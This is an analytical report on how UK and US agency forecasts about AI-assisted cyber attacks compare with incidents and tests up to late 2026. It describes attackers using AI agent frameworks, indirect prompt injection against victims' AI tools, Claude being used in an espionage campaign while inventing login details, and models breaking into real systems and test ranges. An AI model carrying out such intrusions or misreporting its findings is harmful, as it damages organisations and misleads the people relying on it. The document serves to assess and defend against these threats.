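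According to the FBI, the attackers often succeed by combining several small configuration mistakes to gain administrator control. In a hypothetical case, a forgotten supplier website might reveal staff names, a login page might allow unlimited guesses, and one of the guessed accounts might have more rights than its owner needs. None of these would rank high on a list of security problems. The FBI therefore advised organisations to start with the weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems, even if each one looks minor. This advice adds to the NCSC's concern with software flaws, because a company can install every security fix on time and still have all three problems.

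Speed also led the FBI to recommend that software revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the actions afterwards. Chismon wanted a person to weigh each defensive action first. The disagreement is small for revoked credentials, since an employee's access is fairly easy to restore after a false alarm and the NCSC's framework treats reversible actions as less risky. Isolating a machine that runs a hospital's ventilators would be riskier.

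Some of the FBI's advice concerns the victim's own AI systems rather than attackers' use of AI. The FBI said that an AI tool that reads emails or invoices from outsiders should be unable to make payments or alter records without human approval. This is meant to limit the damage from indirect prompt injection, the hidden instructions that the NCSC covered in its 2025 forecast.

CISA published guidance on agentic offensive frameworks in the same week. Skinner reported that the agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. This is firmer evidence than a forecast because CISA was describing its own casework, but "numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred. The FBI said its technical details came from reports it had received and from its own investigations. According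 to ThreatRoundup's summary, it named no victims and gave no count of incidents. Some of the FBI's cases may be the same as CISA's. The FBI's sentence about critical infrastructure also refers to "targeting", which can include failed attempts, so it does not show how many intrusions succeeded.

One would expect a free tool that automates intrusion to help novices. Removing ARTEX from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October also seems to have had little effect. ThreatRoundup cited a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Many of those may belong to researchers and authorised testers. Skilled groups can download free software too, and people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, so the spread of ARTEX is suggestive but doesn't settle who has gained most from it.

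### "Not years, it is months"

The heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber security agencies published a joint statement on 22 June 2026. The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, and David Imbordino of the NSA's Cyber Security Directorate signed for the US, and Richard Horne signed for the NCSC. Neither the FBI nor the ODNI signed the statement.

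The Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that the most advanced AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." It is unclear whether they meant that within months the models would exceed expectations, attackers would put them to use, or the transformation would be complete. CyberScoop took the agencies to mean that hacking abilities like those of the leading restricted models would reach the general public within the year. That is a sensible guess, but the agencies named no models and gave no release dates. Later in the statement, they used "months, not years" to make a different and more modest point, that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date that quickly.

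The sentence on attackers is blunter than anything in the Annual Threat Assessments. The agencies wrote that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex. They stated this in the present tense, without "likely" or "probably", and cited no incident, figure or study. They also wrote that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, which matches the NCSC's 2025 forecast.

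The missing evidence matters less here than it would in an intelligence assessment, because the agencies were urging boards and chief executives to disconnect systems that need not be online, install fixes faster, replace unsupported equipment, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that "these actions are not new", and most of them would benefit a company even if AI turned out to help attackers very little. However, the statement adds no new facts to support the claim about novices, only the authority of six agencies.

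### Why the American texts say little about skill

None of these US publications rates AI's benefit separately for leading states, capable groups and novices, as the NCSC did in its 2024 table. The ODNI comes closest to the NCSC's method because its analysts also have to use graded probability words, but it sorts attackers by country and motive rather than by skill. A forecast about "ransomware groups" therefore covers both a gang with its own programmers and a beginner who rents everything from others, although the NCSC expected AI to help them differently.

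The ODNI, the FBI and CISA each have a reason to leave attackers' skill out of their assessments. The ODNI informs members of Congress, who need to know which government is behind a threat when they decide on sanctions or military budgets. The FBI starts from complaints, and victims can describe a faked voice on the telephone but not the skill of the person who faked it. The attacker's ability makes little difference to CISA's advice, since a hospital should close an exposed login page whether an amateur or a foreign military is trying passwords on it. The US texts therefore provide little support for the claim that AI favours less skilled attackers, but they don't contradict it either.

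A document's purpose seems to shape its wording more than its writers' nationality does. Horne signed the June statement, which contains no graded probabilities, although his own agency's forecasts contain many.

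## How the forecasts compare with the attacks recorded since

By December 2026, the NCSC's best-supported forecast was that AI would improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. Its forecast of more attacks gained support only that autumn. That support came mostly from the agency's own account of events, because its incident counts show no steady trend.

| Forecast | Verdict in December 2026 |
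|---|---|
| More attacks | 2024 version not testable; 2025 version supported since September 2026, size unknown |
| Old methods improved, not new ones | Borne out so far |
| Faster exploitation of known vulnerabilities | Plausible, but nobody has published a direct measurement |
| Help to novices | Not testable on public evidence |
| Fully automated advanced attack "unlikely" to 2027 | Not contradicted, but the estimate now looks low |

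### Incident counts

Each NCSC Annual Review counts incidents over the twelve months ending in August. The 2026 figures come from Constantin, and the earlier figures come from CPO Magazine and the NCSC.

| Year to August | Cases needing NCSC support | Nationally significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The forecast would seem right in 2025 and wrong in 2026 if judged by the "nationally significant" column alone. But the number of attacks reported to the agency rose 6% in the latest year, from 1,727 to 1,831, while the number of cases needing support fell by a fifth.

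Part of the swing may come from how staff classify cases. In the 2025 review, according to Insurance Times, a nationally significant attack had a "serious impact" on a large organisation or on government, or posed a "considerable risk" to central government or essential services. Staff have to judge whether a case meets either description. The label covers three categories of severity, and CPO Magazine reported that none of the 204 cases fell into the top category and 18 into the next. That leaves 186 in the lowest, and a slightly stricter reading of "serious" could remove dozens of them. Constantin's article on the 2026 review does not compare its figures with earlier years, and without evidence that the NCSC applied the same test throughout, neither the jump nor the fall is a reliable trend.

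The counts are also a poor measure of impact. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover is a single case, but the carmaker put its direct costs at about £196 million, and the NCSC said the attack contributed to the UK economy growing by only 0.1% in the third quarter of that year. And the counts include few of the organisations that may have been compromised. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected compromise, about 25 times the number of cases its incident team supported.

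The dates of some figures are also uncertain. In June 2026 Horne said the agency had managed 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its suppliers. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) placed them between January and May 2026, but Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* placed them in the twelve months to May. Telecompaper's version fits the Annual Review better. If all 200 had occurred in five months, infrastructure alone would have accounted for about 60% of the whole year's 337 cases, without counting the other seven months.

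The NCSC treated its first forecast, made in January 2024, as fulfilled within the year. In the foreword to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), Pat McFadden stated the prediction as fact, writing that criminals were "using AI to increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks". The foreword gives no count of attacks that involved AI.

### A "marked rise" three weeks after none

In September, and again on 3 November 2026, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a matching rise in attacks. Horne said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. This was the main finding of its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*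 (2026), as quoted in Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. The earlier one compared exploitation with the surge in newly found flaws. The attacks in the later one mostly didn't use new flaws, so fixing new flaws in software such as Linux wouldn't have stopped most of them. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that attackers were using badly configured systems, factory-set passwords, and passwords and keys that staff had accidentally left in shared code.

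AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total stays the same. Suppose a country had 100 attacks in August, 10 of them AI-assisted, and 100 in October, 40 of them AI-assisted. Officials could truthfully report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and no rise in attacks overall.

Horne's statement on 3 November does not fully fit with a rise that began in September, which should have been at least partly visible by then. He spoke of an increase in the coming months, and his audience could reasonably have concluded that it had not started. The NCSC said that organisations in several sectors had reported AI-assisted attacks, but not how many it had seen. Faisal wrote that some of the attacks had caused downtime and others had given the attackers access they could use later.

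A published count of breach reports could overstate the growth in attacks, because one intrusion at a company that stores data for hundreds of clients may lead all of them to report. Suppose a privacy regulator received 200 reports a month in the spring and 800 in 15 days of October. Reports would have risen from fewer than seven a day to about 53, but break-ins may have risen by less.

The NCSC's 2025 forecast of more frequent intrusions still has some support from its own casework and from American warnings in autumn 2026. This evidence does not support the 2024 forecast, which covered the two years to January 2026 and so ended eight months before the rise in intrusions began. During those two years, the number of cases the NCSC supported stayed flat. The number of serious cases doubled, but no one has traced that increase to AI.

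### Old weaknesses, faster attacks

The forecast that AI would improve existing methods has held up well. The NCSC wrote on 24 November that attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that their AI agents ran software a typical attacker could already get. Constantin reported that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the 2026 review began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote services. But these categories are broad. An attack on a public-facing application through a previously unknown flaw would still fall into the first, and a truly new method might go unnoticed.

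The evidence on speed is less direct. The 2025 forecast was about the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. The NCSC's November post, as Faisal reported it, said that an AI agent can go from discovery to exploitation in minutes. That time is measured from when the attacker finds a weakness in a particular victim's system, and some weaknesses, such as a password left in shared code, have no disclosure date. The autumn attacks show that attackers have become faster, but not that the time between disclosure and exploitation has shrunk.

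How long an organisation is exposed depends on how quickly it installs updates as well as on that interval. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. A hospital that has to test and install 300 fixes in a month instead of 30 will probably take longer to install each one. Its exposure to known vulnerabilities could then grow even if attackers took as long as before to exploit them.

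### Whether novices gained

In its November post, the NCSC said attackers were pairing agentic offensive frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. It said the frameworks gave "an uplift in capability", but had also said that the tools gave no new capability. Both statements can be true for an expert, who gains speed and persistence but no new technique, while the same software amounts to a new ability for someone who could never have used the tools competently on their own.

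There is no public record of who the attackers were or what they could do before. Martin reported that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX, which had reportedly played a part in a breach at the European Commission in October. Whitehouse's warning about flaws concerned the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" rather than novices. A fair test would compare the same attackers' earlier work with what they do now, or count how many had no earlier record. Neither the NCSC nor the US agencies have published such a test.

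### Automation in real attacks

Six months after the NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely", Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, described a campaign that came close to full automation. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that a group Anthropic believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

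The case supports the NCSC's forecast that skilled attackers would automate parts of an attack but stay involved. One reason the attackers stayed involved is that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret it had stolen, so somebody had to check its work. The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because the remaining steps included decisions on whether to proceed, and each of those may matter more than a typical step.

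Some security researchers doubted the account because Anthropic had published no technical traces that other companies could look for on their own networks. They also suspected that a company selling AI had reason to make it look powerful. But Anthropic could see what its customers asked Claude to do, which few victims or investigators can.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. Martin wrote that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. No criminal or spy was behind these intrusions, and most were too simple to fall under a forecast about advanced attacks. But they show that a model can break into a real organisation without an attacker guiding it.

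### The AI Security Institute's test

The strongest evidence on automation comes from laboratory tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company with valuable commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weak path for the model to find.

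| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), whose title refers to the fastest run. AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. No model had completed AISI's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended company until April. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

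Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which public users cannot do. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that no security team was watching the network or responding. It also reported that a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though the error did not give them login details. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

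A model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all twelve runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so twelve successes don't show that the true rate is close to 100%. All twelve runs were also on the same network, so they measure how reliably the model breaks into Zero Energy and don't show how often it would succeed against companies in general. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard", up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any rated "Elite".

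The most important difference between the test and real attacks is that the test had no defenders. The NCSC said in November that agentic frameworks are easy to detect because they try everything they find and generate a lot of traffic. This didn't hinder the models in Zero Energy, but at a company with a good security team it could get the attack stopped within minutes. AISI said its results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do harm on a live network.

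The NCSC responded on 1 December in a post by Peter Haigh. According to KBY Technologies, the agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" but warned readers not to take it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise "a proportion" of British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. This is much vaguer than the NCSC's formal forecasts, because "possible" is not a term on the probability yardstick and "a proportion" can be any size. The agency gave more exact practical advice, asking organisations to disconnect whatever doesn't need the internet and to install fixes on the rest "within hours (rather than days)".

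The agency also expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, within the period of the 2025 forecast, because AISI reports that they trail the leading models by about four to six months. The safeguards will matter less then, since people who run an open model on their own machines can remove them. An analyst making the forecast afresh in December 2026 would have good reason to choose a higher band than "unlikely", which means a 25 to 35% chance. A fully automated advanced attack would not prove the original forecast wrong, though, because events with that probability happen fairly often.

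### Criticisms and the agencies' answers

As with the FBI's complaint figures, a reported rise in AI-assisted attacks might only mean that more victims suspect AI was used. The NCSC's best answer is that the new frameworks leave signs a human attacker doesn't, such as very rapid retries and unusual volumes of requests, and one of the three people who wrote its November post is an incident handler. These signs help identify noisy attacks but not a well-written phishing email, and the NCSC conceded that future frameworks may be quieter. If the agency ever publishes figures, they will therefore probably miss the most careful attackers.

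A forecast that gives only a direction is also hard to refute, and "almost certainly" makes it sound more informative than it is. In the NCSC's defence, a minister deciding whether to replace old hospital computers needs to know the direction years before anyone can measure the size of the effect, and inventing a figure would mislead more than giving no figure. Two of the agency's other judgements are easier to refute because they exclude things that could well happen: its 2024 judgement that AI help with finding flaws would mostly be limited to capable attackers, and its 2025 judgement on full automation.

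Other researchers have found criminals less enthusiastic about AI than the forecasts might suggest. In *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* (2025), the British security company Sophos revisited several underground forums and found many users still sceptical, with only a slight shift since its first survey. The agencies can reply that spies don't discuss their methods on criminal forums, and that the survey came a year and a half before ARTEX. Faisal cited a more recent view from Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, which is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. CrowdStrike sells protection against such groups, so it too has a commercial interest.

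The NCSC also has something to gain from alarm. In the review that warned of an "unprecedented" rise in incidents, it announced a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the economy. But the same review reported a fall in nationally significant incidents from 204 to 80, and three weeks later the NCSC wrote that good practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen. An agency trying to frighten people would have little reason to publish either statement.
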